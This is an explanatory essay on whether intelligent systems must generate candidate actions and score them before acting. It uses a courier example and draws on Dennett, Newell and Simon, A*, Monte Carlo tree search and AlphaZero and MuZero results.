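# Whether intelligence requires generating candidate actions and scoring them before acting

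## What it means to generate options and score them before acting

According to a common account in psychology, economics and artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent (a person, an animal or a machine) comes up with several possible actions, works out what each would lead to, and picks the one with the best result before acting. Some writers on AI go further and hold that any system able to solve new problems must work this way. Whether they are right depends largely on exactly what they are claiming.

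A courier has one parcel to deliver and can choose among three routes. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The main road takes 15 minutes, with a 10 percent chance of a 30-minute delay. The bridge route takes 12 minutes, with a 50 percent chance of the same delay. The average times are 20 minutes for the ring road, 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 18 for the main road, and 12 + 0.5 × 30 = 27 for the bridge, so the courier takes the main road.

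The three routes are *candidates*, which are possible actions or plans that a system represents before committing to any of them. The *proposer* (sometimes called the generator or actor) produces the candidates, and here it is the courier's memory of the streets. Her *world model* predicts what would follow from an action, and it consists of the driving times and the odds of a jam. The *objective* is the standard for ranking outcomes, and hers is the fewest minutes on average. The *evaluator* (also called the critic, grader or verifier) scores candidates or their predicted outcomes by that standard, and here the scores were 20, 18 and 27. She used *lookahead*, because she chose her present step based on predictions about later ones. She also did a small *search*, which means finding an acceptable element in a large space of possibilities, by any method.

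A *policy* is a rule or network that maps a situation directly to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, after a year in the job, the courier may turn onto the main road every morning without considering the other two routes. Learning a direct mapping from problems to good answers, so that little or no search is needed when a problem arrives, is called *amortised optimisation*. Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, often use "policy" more broadly, for anything that determines an agent's behaviour, including a search process. The narrower sense distinguishes acting on a direct mapping from generating and scoring options first.

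Options are representations inside the chooser, not features of the surroundings. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch, 2013) defines them as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action". Someone who considers going to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed, has therefore generated an option, though one with zero feasibility. Idly imagining an action doesn't count, because the person has to treat it as something to decide on, though not necessarily consciously. *Option generation in decision-making research* (Kolodny, 2013) accepts the definition but objects that it doesn't explain how option generation happens. Kolodny points out that a working model would have to contain internal representations of actions, goals and the relevant parts of the world. A person can be asked about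 these representations, but with a rat or a neural network, most of the work is finding them.

### Arbital's four requirements

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an article on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, has a compact statement of the account. A consequentialist, in its sense, does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y and it prefers Y to the alternatives. People go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford tomorrow, whatever they think of airports. Arbital lists four requirements for this:

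1. predicting or guessing the outcomes of different actions or policies;
2. ordering outcomes from lowest to highest;
3. searching out actions that, by those predictions, lead to high-ranking outcomes;
4. outputting those actions.

Generating and scoring options is unrelated to consequentialism in ethics, the view that consequences determine whether an act is right. Even a burglar who works out which window will open most quietly meets all four requirements.

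So does the courier. Her case also shows why Arbital adds that a ranking of outcomes isn't enough for an agent with uncertain forecasts, which needs a utility function that gives each outcome a number. If she knows only that earlier is better, she can rank all the possible journeys (12, 15, 20, 42 and 45 minutes), but she can't choose between a certain 20 minutes on the ring road and a gamble on 15 or 45 on the main road. She would take the main road if she compared average times, but the ring road if her customer were content with anything under 25 minutes and furious after that.

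The requirements on the list are weaker than people tend to assume. The third doesn't mention holding a set of candidates side by side. Arbital itself describes backward chaining, in which one starts from the desired outcome, works out what would bring it about, and repeats this step until reaching something one can do now. The courier could work back from the customer's door in this way. The list also doesn't require different parts to do the predicting, ranking and searching, or the search to end before the first action begins.

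### Four claims inside one

It helps to split the account into four parts:

- (a) An observer can describe the system's behaviour as if it compared options.
- (b) Proposing and evaluating both really occur inside the system.
- (c) The two functions are *separable*: one can change or stop while the other goes on working as before.
- (d) Both are complete before action begins.

Parts (c) and (d) make sense only where (b) holds. Otherwise each can be true or false whatever the others are.

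Part (a) is very easy to satisfy, because any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility under some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) sets out this old observation. Even a creature that only twitches qualifies, since one can write down a function that scores exactly those twitches highest. To be a substantial claim, (a) has to mean that some fairly simple objective predicts what the system will do, including in conditions where nobody has yet observed it. Even this stronger claim is only about the system's external behaviour.

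Arbital uses the term "pseudoconsequentialists" for systems that act as if they generate and score options but lack the machinery to do so. A program that has learned the video game Pong may just repeat what won last time, with no model of what happens if the paddle moves. Natural selection shapes whole organisms around reproduction without forecasting anything, and the difference becomes visible when the environment changes, as when humans started using birth control and their genes went on reflecting the old conditions. Similarly, the courier may have a colleague who takes the main road from habit. On an ordinary day, nobody watching could tell the two apart. But suppose roadworks raise the chance of delay on the main road to 50 percent, so that its average time goes from 18 minutes to 30. The courier who calculates hears about it on the radio and switches to the ring road, while the colleague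 keeps driving into the queue, possibly for weeks.

Behaviour can also understate what a system is capable of. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that outside constraints may stop a system from doing what it otherwise could. For example, a courier who has compared her routes can't act on the comparison while she is stuck behind a locked depot gate. The paper's opposite case is the thermostat, which responds sensibly to temperature but has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives.

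Answering (b) therefore requires looking inside the system. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), for example, includes an indicator for whether a system explicitly considers alternative courses of action or weighs their merits, with evidence to come from internal states or activations. It lists planning competence, the ability to solve problems that need complex multistep plans, as a separate item. Separating the two seems right to me only if a system could have that competence without comparing alternatives, which (b) leaves open.

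Researchers who worry about mesa-optimisers, trained networks that run a search of their own inside, are worrying about (b).

An engineer can design a system to make (c) true. In slides on a design for autonomous AI, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2022) drew the actor, the world model and the cost module as separate boxes, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists six separate modules. The modules still influence one another, because each can pass gradients, which are signals about how a small change in its input would alter a score, back to the modules that feed it. The design also has a reactive mode, in which a policy module computes an action straight from the perceived state. A machine can therefore have every part in the account and still, on a given occasion, act without comparing anything.

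Not all psychologists who divide decisions into stages arrange the stages in a single sequence. Kalis and colleagues note that some models have repeated cycles, and that a person may already be doing some evaluating while generating options.

The strongest claim about necessity is that any intelligence must compare options, and a single intelligent system that never does so would refute it. A more guarded claim is that comparison is necessary for new problems under limited resources. Both qualifications matter. If thirty roads can each be clear or jammed, there are 2³⁰ traffic patterns, a little over a billion. A courier with a table of the best route for every pattern would choose perfectly without comparing anything on the day. But somebody has to fill in the table, and it has no entry for a street that opened this morning. The argument for necessity starts from these two limits. The most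 modest claim is that comparison is merely useful. Picking at random among the three routes would take the courier 21.7 minutes on average, so scoring them saves her 3.7 minutes. It saves her two minutes compared with always taking the ring road.

### Three tests

**Exchange.** Replace the objective and see whether the same proposer now serves the new one. The courier's three routes look like this under three objectives:

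| Route | Average time | Longest possible time | Chance of arriving within 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 20 min | 20 min | 0% |
| Main road | 18 min | 45 min | 0% |
| Bridge | 27 min | 42 min | 50% |

If a customer wants a guarantee, the courier should take the ring road. If the parcel holds a medicine that is useless after 13 minutes, she should risk the bridge. She passes because her choice changes with the objective, even though her memory of the streets and her estimates of the traffic stay the same. Her colleague who acts from habit fails, unless the news about the medicine makes him stop and think, in which case he is no longer acting from habit.

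Her success on this test is limited, though. Suppose she is carrying a crate of eggs and needs the smoothest road. She thought of the three routes because they are fast, and the smoothest may be a fourth that never occurred to her. Kalis and colleagues say that options usually carry an "evaluative load" from the start. For example, nobody deciding what to do lists buying seven cans of tomatoes, then eight. The proposer therefore already reflects some of the old objective. This makes the result of exchanging objectives a matter of degree, which should be measured by how far the old proposer falls short of one made for the new objective.

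Generating options and scoring them can each survive the loss of the other. The courier could lose her arithmetic and still name three routes. If she lost her memory of the streets instead, she could still score routes that a dispatcher read out to her, along with their times and odds.

The reasoning behind this test comes from experimental psychology. In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003), Sternberg defines two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter needs one manipulation that affects part A but not part B, and another that does the reverse. His longer treatment, *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (2001), calls this selective influence. Showing that a manipulation doesn't affect a part is harder than showing that it does, because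 a failure to find a significant effect may only mean that the data were noisy.

Sternberg's illustration is an experiment that Osman and colleagues published in 1992. The position of a symbol on a screen told participants which hand to use, and whether it was a letter or a digit told them whether to respond at all. When the link between position and hand was made less natural, participants took 121 milliseconds longer to select a response but only 3 milliseconds longer to decide whether to carry it out. When the letters and digits were made harder to tell apart, that decision took 43 milliseconds longer and the selection 2.5 milliseconds longer. Choosing a hand and deciding whether to move it are not quite the same as proposing and evaluating an action, and with only six participants, the true effect on selection in the second case could be as large as 15 milliseconds. The experiment is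 still a clear example of the kind of evidence that supports separability.

Outright damage is less precise than these adjustments because it can replace one operation with another instead of weakening it. A courier who can no longer do arithmetic might take the main road out of habit, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she was still evaluating her options. Sternberg also warns against confusing processes, which unfold in time, with processors, which are parts of a machine. If one injury abolishes both proposing and evaluating, they may still be separate processes that relied on the same tissue.

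**Order.** Does the system complete a candidate before scoring it, and does it score before acting? The courier as described does both, since she plans three complete routes, then scores them, and then starts the van.

Small changes to the story undo either answer. Suppose she considers the bridge last, with 18 minutes to beat. The expected delay there is 15 minutes, so once she has traced the first four minutes of driving, the total is 19. She can then drop the route without recalling the rest, which means she has scored an incomplete candidate. Or suppose all three routes begin with the same five minutes of road. She can set off at once and compare them at a red light. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes language-model agents that work in a similar loop of assessing, acting, observing and reassessing. In both versions of the story she still proposes and evaluates routes,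 and an injury could still take away one ability and spare the other. Similarly, in the 1992 experiment, the two processes responded to different manipulations, and other features of the data indicate that they ran in parallel.

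## The argument that solving new problems requires both steps

According to the argument for necessity, a courier with no stored answer for a new street has to think of routes and score them, and so does any intelligent system in her position. The argument has five premises:

1. Intelligence includes solving problems that one has not met before.
2. For these problems, no stored response is available.
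3. Trying responses in the world is slow, costly or fatal.
4. So one has to try them in a model of the world.
5. A trial needs something to try and a standard to judge it by.

If all five premises hold, a system that solves new problems has to produce candidate actions and evaluate them before it acts. The fifth is close to a definition, since a trial can't succeed or fail without a standard. The other four are open to dispute, and so is the fourth's unstated assumption that trying things is the only way to find a response one doesn't already have.

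### From natural selection to imagined trials

The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed the general idea in 1960 and called it "blind variation and selective retention". He argued that people reach creative ideas by producing variants without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do. The theory resembles Darwin's, applied to the mind. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), a set of lecture slides on the theory, traces it to Alexander Bain's *The Senses and the Intellect* (1855), which came out before *On the Origin of Species*.

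The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (1975) starts from a remark by the poet Paul Valéry: "It takes two to invent anything." Valéry meant two roles inside one inventor, one making up combinations and the other choosing among them. The law of effect in the title is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat actions that succeed and abandon those that fail. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), Dennett held that wherever anything becomes better adapted, a process of generating and testing must underlie the change. A blog post about Dennett's paper, *behaviourism and the inner environment* (2006), links this view to B. F. Skinner's search for explanations of learning that don't assume an intelligent chooser inside the learner.

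The phrase "at the bottom of it" allows the generating and testing to have happened in the past, outside the system that acts. Beavers' dam-building came from generating and testing, through natural selection acting on many beavers, but an individual beaver may compare nothing when it builds a dam. Even if Dennett is right about where all good design comes from, it doesn't follow that a system must generate and test when it faces a problem. That conclusion requires a further reason to think the testing must happen inside the system at that time.

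In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) described a "Tower of Generate-and-Test" that sorts creatures by where their testing happens. Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination produce them blindly, and the environment then tests each whole organism. Skinnerian creatures can also vary their actions during their lives and repeat those that bring a reward, which works well as long as no early error kills them. Popperian creatures weed out the worst actions before performing any. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead", a phrase Godfrey-Smith traces to a lecture Popper gave in Cambridge in November 1977. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, are on the top floor. They improve their thinking with tools that others have designed, above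 all words.

The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is the step from the third premise to the fourth. Dennett argued that if the world doesn't provide the feedback, it must come from an inner environment that favours mostly the same actions as the world would. That environment must contain a lot of information about the world, but it doesn't have to be a replica. In his example, a little stove in the head doesn't have to be hot enough to burn a little finger in the head. He called the scheme "outrageously oversimplified" at the time, and Dennett (2018) still described it as idealised.

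### A hole in a sheet of paper

A more mechanical version of the argument in AI alignment is the "thinking loop". An actor proposes a plan, a model predicts the outcome, and a critic judges how good it is. If the outcome isn't good enough, the actor adjusts the plan or proposes another. Proponents expect any AI that can solve difficult real-world problems to need a similar structure.

They illustrate it with the puzzle of cutting a hole in a sheet of paper that you can fit through. An obvious first idea is to cut a big rectangle. In an A4 sheet (210 by 297 millimetres), leaving a one-centimetre rim makes a hole 93 centimetres around, which is big enough only for someone slim. A better way is to fold the sheet lengthwise and cut slits across it about a centimetre apart, alternately from the fold and from the open edges. The first and last slits start at the fold, and every slit stops just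 short of the far side. Cutting along the fold, except at the two end strips, then opens the sheet into a zigzag ring roughly six metres around.

The puzzle fits the argument well so far. Someone who has never heard of the trick has no stored answer, but she can picture various cuts, notice that the rectangle is too small, and go on to another idea without touching the scissors.

The paper-cutting example doesn't support the third premise, however, because a person with a pile of scrap could keep cutting until something worked. Imagining the cuts first is tidier and probably faster, but it isn't necessary. The premise is convincing for bridges and doses of medicine, but much less so for a small computer program, which its author can run hundreds of times in an afternoon at no risk. When real trials are easy and safe, the argument shows at most that imagined ones are useful.

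### What counts as a new problem

The second premise depends on what "new" means. If a problem is new whenever the system hasn't met exactly that problem before, then new problems are very common, and stored responses deal with a large share of them. Godfrey-Smith describes experiments in which bees learned to choose the larger of two stimuli and then did so with pairs of other sizes. They succeeded even when the smaller object was more like the one they had learned to choose. The bees had evidently stored a rule that covers pairs they had never seen. In the same way, the courier may have learned that wide streets leading away from the market are fast, and turn into the new street without considering alternatives. Trained networks that play strong chess without search also face unfamiliar positions in nearly every game.

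If a problem instead counts as new only when nothing the system has stored will solve it, the second premise is true by definition. But the argument then covers far fewer problems, and one can't identify them without knowing what the system has stored. A defender of the argument needs to use the same meaning in both premises. It's easy to use the loose meaning in the first, so that new problems are common, and then switch to the strict one in the second, so that stored solutions can't work.

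Stored responses do sometimes fail. In Dennett's favourite example, an experimenter named Wilsson played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, and beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Their routine works as long as the sound of running water means a leak. Dennett contrasts two ways of designing a control system. One gives each part only the information it needs for its own job, which is enough while the surroundings stay predictable. The other gives each part as much knowledge of the whole project as possible, so that the system can improvise when something unexpected happens. The argument for proposing and evaluating options applies to these unexpected cases, where old regularities no longer hold. If skills can generalise or recombine, then not every new problem requires comparing options, and the argument covers only problems that the system's existing skills can't solve.

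Even for new problems, someone else may already have the response, and a Gregorian creature can ask for it. A person who looks up the paper trick and follows the instructions has done something she couldn't do before, without inventing any cuts or testing them in her imagination. Someone must have found the trick first, but this only repeats Dennett's earlier point that there was testing somewhere in the past.

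### How blind the proposer has to be

Campbell's critics have mostly objected to the word "blind". People rarely produce ideas at random, and nobody working on the paper puzzle considers burning the sheet. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, notes that the dispute was still unsettled after more than half a century, and suspects that neither side had defined its terms. He describes each idea by three quantities: how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness.

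The last of these decides how much work is left for an evaluator. Someone who learned the paper trick at school will very likely think of the zigzag and already knows that it works, so checking it adds nothing. A person who hits on the zigzag by chance has an equally useful idea but has to check it, because as far as she knows the paper could fall apart into ribbons. Most real cases are somewhere in between, like an engineer's first sketch, which is much better than chance but still needs its calculations.

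Giving up blindness therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does make the two functions less separable than the argument suggests. A well-informed proposer has already done part of the evaluating by not bringing up bad ideas, as when only fast routes occurred to the courier. If the proposer's foreknowledge were complete, the system would need no evaluation and would simply be acting on a policy. Simonton (2001) already acknowledged in *Creativity as cognitive selection* that human creativity operates by more than one cognitive process, so we shouldn't expect the balance between proposing and evaluating to be the same every time.

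### Solving without trying

Proponents of the thinking loop concede that the actor may be closely intertwined with the model, and so give up the claim that proposing and evaluating belong to distinct parts. They also concede that a system may judge the beginning of a plan before it has produced the rest. Neither concession affects the claim that both functions occur.

Proponents also allow that a capable AI might generate and score candidates only implicitly. This is hard to distinguish from the much weaker claim that the system behaves as if it compared options, unless someone can say what inside the system would count as a candidate and what would count as its score.

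Another argument for keeping the actor and the critic separate is based on how they learn. If one learning process adjusted both to make the scores as high as possible, the easiest way to succeed would be to make the critic give everything an infinite score. The critic therefore needs its own training signal. This seems right, but it only shows that the two need different training signals. After training, they could still share most of their machinery, and damage to one could damage the other.

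The most damaging concession is that a system can sometimes solve for the right action directly. If outcomes depend on actions by a linear formula, the system can invert the formula to calculate the action that produces the desired outcome. It uses a model and a goal, but it never scores a candidate that it might reject. This contradicts the unstated assumption that a system can only find an unknown response by trying things.

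Part of the paper puzzle can be solved in a similar way. The sheet has an area of 62,370 square millimetres, so cutting all of it into a ribbon *w* millimetres wide gives a length of about 62,370/*w* millimetres. For a loop of two metres, the ribbon should be about 31 millimetres wide. The solver now knows roughly what the rim of the hole has to look like without having considered any cuts. She still needs a pattern of cuts that leaves the ribbon in one closed loop, and she may well have to try a few in her head to find it. Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that hard problems tend to have a part like this, which has to be solved by trying out candidates. But the size of that part varies from problem to problem, and the claim that both steps are necessary is true only if every new problem has one.

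An animal can also avoid dangerous mistakes without forecasting them. Nematode worms, which have about 300 neurons, learn to avoid food that has made them sick. Godfrey-Smith suggests that the worm may only associate the taste with an unpleasant state it already tends to avoid. If so, the worm screens out a harmful action in advance without working out what eating would lead to. He uses this kind of learning against Dennett, who in some discussions counts fish as Popperian because they use information from their surroundings to filter their actions. Godfrey-Smith objects that an animal can filter its actions without assessing their consequences, and that without such an assessment the "test" half of generate-and-test has not moved inside the animal.

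Godfrey-Smith thinks that moving trial and error inside the head is difficult and may require causal reasoning. An animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall might learn to look for fruit on windy days. A cleverer animal would realise that it could shake the branch itself. In 2014, Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box with this structure. The children worked out that they could produce the effect themselves, but the crows did not. Godfrey-Smith leaves it open whether understanding a cause in this way always involves trying out actions in the imagination. If it doesn't, the fourth premise leaves out another way of reaching a new solution.

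### An agent that rehearses

In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) at the Astera Institute in California tested the argument under controlled conditions. The team trained an artificial agent in a simple grid world and then gave it a problem it couldn't have encountered before. They define "thinking" as generating, evaluating and selecting actions internally, so their agent is a simple version of the thinking loop.

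The world contains zombies, which follow the agent and take points from it when they touch it, and "angels", which wander and kill zombies on contact. The agent can use each "killer" block once, either to kill a creature or to break through a soft wall. In the test, the agent starts in the open among four zombies, with a single killer block nearby. Angels are shut in one room and a cow in another, each behind a soft door. Killing one zombie leaves the agent defenceless against the rest, and the cow is a distraction. The best plan is to break the angels' door and let them kill the zombies, which earns 2 points per zombie, or 8 in total.

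During training, the team let any two of zombies, angels and killer blocks appear in the same task, but never all three. The agent could therefore learn that angels kill zombies and that killer blocks open doors, but it could not learn from any training task to open a door so that angels would kill zombies.

Each episode had three rehearsals of 30 steps, all from the same starting position, and then one real trial of 30 steps. The agent was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, and this memory carried over from the rehearsals into the real trial. Only points from the real trial counted in training. To make rehearsing worthwhile, the team repeatedly generated batches of random tasks and added to the training set the tenth of each batch on which the agent's score improved most between the first rehearsal and the real trial. The rehearsals took place in the game simulator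 during training. For the test, the team replaced the simulator with a world model, a separate network that had learned to predict what the agent would observe next.

On the test task, the agent rarely broke the angels' door in its first rehearsal, but it did so more often in each later one and settled on that plan. Over training, its score in the first rehearsal fell while its score in the real trial rose, then levelled off well below 8. The agent did clearly better when it rehearsed in the true simulator instead of its own world model, opening the right door about 85 percent of the time. The team traced most of the world model's shortfall to the component that predicts the next step.

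The team uses the score from the first rehearsal to represent performance without thinking, which probably makes thinking look better than it is. Training didn't reward the agent for doing well in that rehearsal, so the agent may have used it to explore. The team's selection of tasks also favoured those in which the agent did badly at first and well later. A better comparison would be an agent trained from the start to act at once, with the same combination withheld, but the team doesn't report one.

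A second manipulation provides better evidence. The team froze the trained network and changed how many points the agent saw in its simulated rehearsals when an angel killed a zombie. At the usual 2 points, the agent opened the angels' door in 86 percent of real trials. At 0 points, it did so in 61 percent, and at minus 4 in 25 percent. The agent was therefore using the results of its rehearsals, not just following an existing tendency to open the door. Opening it at 0 points isn't necessarily an error, because dead zombies can't touch the agent even if their deaths earn nothing. Opening it at minus 4 is harder to justify and suggests that some fixed bias remained.

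The result is mixed for the second premise. The agent had no stored solution to the whole task, and what it had stored was apparently not enough for it to open the right door reliably on a first attempt. But it had nearly all the pieces, and it had been trained to rehearse. The Obelisk Team also points out that some new tasks need no thinking, because an agent can deal with each element separately using what it already knows. Withholding a combination guarantees only that a task is new in the loose sense, so one has to test for each task whether stored skills suffice.

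On the fourth premise, the experiment shows that trials in a model can replace trials in the world, but not that they must. Rehearsing in the true simulator is ordinary trial and error with no penalty for retries, and it worked better than rehearsing in the world model. The world model was a less demanding but less accurate substitute, useful only where real retries are hard to make, as the third premise says they are.

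The experiment also gives less support to a division into parts than the thinking loop might suggest. The world model is a separate network and supplies the imagined points, but no component is dedicated to comparing the three rehearsals. The same recurrent network chooses the imagined actions, receives the points and later acts in the real trial. Because the design always put 90 imagined steps before the first real one, the experiment couldn't show whether an agent that alternated between rehearsing and acting would have done worse.

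## Search algorithms that generate and score: generate-and-test, A* and Monte Carlo tree search

A conventional search program is easier to inspect than a trained network like the Obelisk Team's agent, because a programmer wrote every step and a reader can see which lines of code generate candidates and which score them. Still, some algorithms separate generating from scoring much more cleanly than others.

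### Generate-and-test

Generate-and-test is the simplest of these algorithms. A generator produces candidates one after another, and a test accepts or rejects each one until a candidate passes. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, used this structure to define what a problem is in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). To state a problem, they say, is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of potential solutions. Someone has a problem when they have the test but their generator doesn't immediately produce anything that passes it. This also answers the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is, because a person may be able to recognise a solution without being able to construct one.

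A generate-and-test program can solve the equation 7X + 3 = 4X + 18 by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until both sides are equal. It reaches the solution, 5, on its sixth try. The test only substitutes a number and compares the two sides, so it would work equally well on numbers chosen at random. The generator contains no information about the equation, so the same generator also works for 2X + 1 = X + 9, reaching 8 on its ninth try. This kind of program passes the exchange test completely. Best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and a scorer picks one, has much the same structure.

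Keeping the generator completely separate from the test may force the program to try a huge number of candidates. If the solution is 5/3, a generator that counts whole numbers never reaches it, however good the test is. Newell and Simon wouldn't call the counting generator intelligent. A better one subtracts 4X from both sides, subtracts 3, and divides by 3, producing 3X + 3 = 18, 3X = 15 and X = 5 without any wrong steps. Newell and Simon explain that this generator incorporates part of the test. Each step leaves the solution unchanged and removes some difference between the current expression and the form "X = a number".

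But the better generator is also more specialised. Suppose we instead need an X that makes 7X + 3 divisible by 11. The counting generator still works, finding 9 on its tenth try, but the rules for isolating X don't help because they were written for a different kind of equation.

Newell and Simon's "heuristic search hypothesis" is that systems with limited resources solve problems by generating and modifying symbol structures until one of them is a solution. They count the algebra as a search whose tree never branches. By that standard, calculating an action directly from a linear formula would also be a search and no longer an exception to the argument for necessity. But removing the exception this way weakens the argument, because "search" then includes procedures that never reject anything.

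Newell and Simon also held that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. Chess programs of the time searched trees of up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred, because they considered only moves likely to matter. Newell and Simon therefore thought brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, so in chess at least, evaluating a very large number of positions can make up for generating moves unselectively.

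### A*

A program can also use its scores to decide what to generate next. Newell and Simon describe *best-first search*, which always continues from the point that appears closest to the goal. A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, also takes into account the cost of getting to that point. It gives each place *n* on a map the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest way found so far from the start to *n*, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from *n* to the goal. A* keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the place with the lowest f from the list, generates the places one step further on, and scores them. If it finds a cheaper way to a place it has already reached, it updates the score. It stops when the place it takes from the list is the goal.

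Suppose the courier's map has a depot, four junctions and a customer. One route goes from the depot through A and C to the customer, with legs of 3, 6 and 5 minutes. The other goes through B and D, with legs of 4, 3 and 4 minutes. The estimates h, perhaps based on straight-line distance, are 6 minutes for A and B, 4 for C and D, and 0 for the customer.

| Place explored | New scores (g + h) | List afterwards |
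|---|---|---|
| Depot | A: 3 + 6 = 9; B: 4 + 6 = 10 | A 9, B 10 |
| A | C: 9 + 4 = 13 | B 10, C 13 |
| B | D: 7 + 4 = 11 | D 11, C 13 |
| D | Customer: 11 + 0 = 11 | Customer 11, C 13 |

A* returns the 11-minute route through B and D. It starts with A, which looks best, and turns to B once C scores 13. It never generates the complete 14-minute route through A and C as a candidate, because the first part already scores worse than the route through B and D.

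Changing h changes which steps A* generates. If h is zero everywhere, A* also explores C, completes the 14-minute route and rejects it. If the estimate for B is 12 instead of 6, B scores 16, and A* returns the route through A and C without generating the step from B to D. As long as h never overestimates, A* returns a fastest route. When h does overestimate, A* may never generate part of the fastest route, and later scoring can't correct the omission.

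The generator and evaluator are still separate pieces of code in A*. The procedure that lists the streets leading out of a junction is the same whatever h is, and h affects only where the program applies that procedure. However, A* scores candidate routes before completing them.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A* depends on a usable estimate of the remaining cost. For the board game Go, programmers never wrote a good enough formula for how promising a position is. Monte Carlo tree search does not need such a formula. *Minibal* (2026) describes its original form, in which the program plays out randomised games from a position and uses the results to decide which part of the tree to grow next.

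DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero replaced the random games with a neural network, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. For any position, the network outputs a probability P for each legal move, also called the prior, and a value v for the position as a whole, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe one simulation in the search:

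1. *Selection.* From the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. *Expansion.* It adds that position to the tree, with a prior for each move available there.
3. *Evaluation.* The network gives the new position a value.
4. *Backup.* The program goes back along the path, adds one to each move's visit count and updates each move's average value.

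The score that guides selection is

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far beneath a move, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network considers likely and that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c = 1 and the program has run nine simulations from a position with three moves:

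| Move | P | n | Q | cP√N/(1 + n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.6 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Side | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Centre | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

The program tries the side move in the next simulation. If this leads to a position worth −0.6, the side move's average falls to (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6)/3 = 0 and its score drops to 0.24, so the program tries the corner move in the following simulation. Each evaluation affects what the program generates next, so it doesn't finish listing plans before it starts scoring them.

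When the search ends, the program plays the most-visited move, as *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains. After nine simulations that would be the corner, even though the side move has the higher average value. With so few simulations, the network's initial move probabilities still outweigh the search results.

AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and using the search to train the network. For each position, training reduces the quantity

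(z − v)² − Σ π log P

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and π is each move's share of the visits. The first term moves v towards the actual result. The second moves the priors towards the visit shares, which in the example are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If later searches of similar positions favour the side move, its prior rises, and future searches try it sooner. The proposer therefore absorbs past evaluations. The final AlphaGo Zero network had learned from 29 million games, and its priors carry much of what the searches in those games found.

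Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network with two outputs. When Silver and colleagues trained both designs on the same games, the single network predicted moves slightly less accurately than the separate networks but evaluated positions more accurately. It also made the program about 600 Elo points stronger, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games. They attribute part of the gain to faster computation, but more of it to the shared internal representation. AlphaGo Zero therefore still proposes moves and evaluates positions, but it uses largely the same part of the network for both.

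### How much the search adds

In the same 2017 paper, the full AlphaGo Zero program was rated 5,185 with five seconds per move. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, although ratings this far apart depend on results against opponents in between. The network alone was still rated close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which used search and had beaten the European champion two years earlier.

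This comparison understates the contribution of search, because the network learned its priors from searches. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 backgammon paper by Tesauro and Galperin, describes an experiment without this problem. They took fixed players and added a search that simulated games from each candidate move, which cut the players' average loss per decision by a factor of four or more in some cases. The players had not been trained on the results of that search, so the improvement came from evaluating moves during play.

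Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined each use of search in MuZero separately. MuZero is a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robots and Go on a small board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full system gets 100.

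| Where MuZero used a deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Only to compute targets for learning | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both during training, but not afterwards | 90.3 |
| For both during training, and when tested | 100 |

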